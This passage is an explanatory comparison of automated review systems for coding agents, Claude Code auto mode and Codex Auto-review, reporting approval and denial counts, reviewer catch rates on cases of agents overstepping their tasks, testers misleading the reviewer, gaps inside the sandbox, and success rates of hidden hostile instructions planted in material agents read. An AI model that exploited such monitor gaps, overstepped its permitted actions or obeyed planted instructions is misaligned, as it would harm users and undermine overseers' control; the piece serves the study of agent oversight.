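Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which relies more on a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files and network connections an agent can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent keeps the same sandbox limits, but a reviewing agent, instead of a person, decides on requests to go beyond them.

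*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

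| Feature | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Everything except reading, searching and edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Evidence it uses | User messages and the agent's actions | Also shortened tool outputs, and read-only queries of its own |
| After a denial | The agent gets the reason and retries | The same |
| After repeated denials | A person takes over, or the program ends | The run stops |

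The denial rates of the two systems are not comparable. Seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, and some of the seven may have been correct. Fewer reviews also mean fewer chances for false alarms to accumulate. But the reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the files it has permission to edit. Claude Code has a similar gap for edits inside the project.

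In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers still misled it into approving some commands, and that nobody should treat it as a security guarantee. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex had the highest miss rate of the three products, even though its reviewer had the most information. More evidence about a file doesn't help a reviewer unless it knows which files the user wanted to keep.

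Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review by hiding hostile instructions in the material that agents read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference came from the models. Without any checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.
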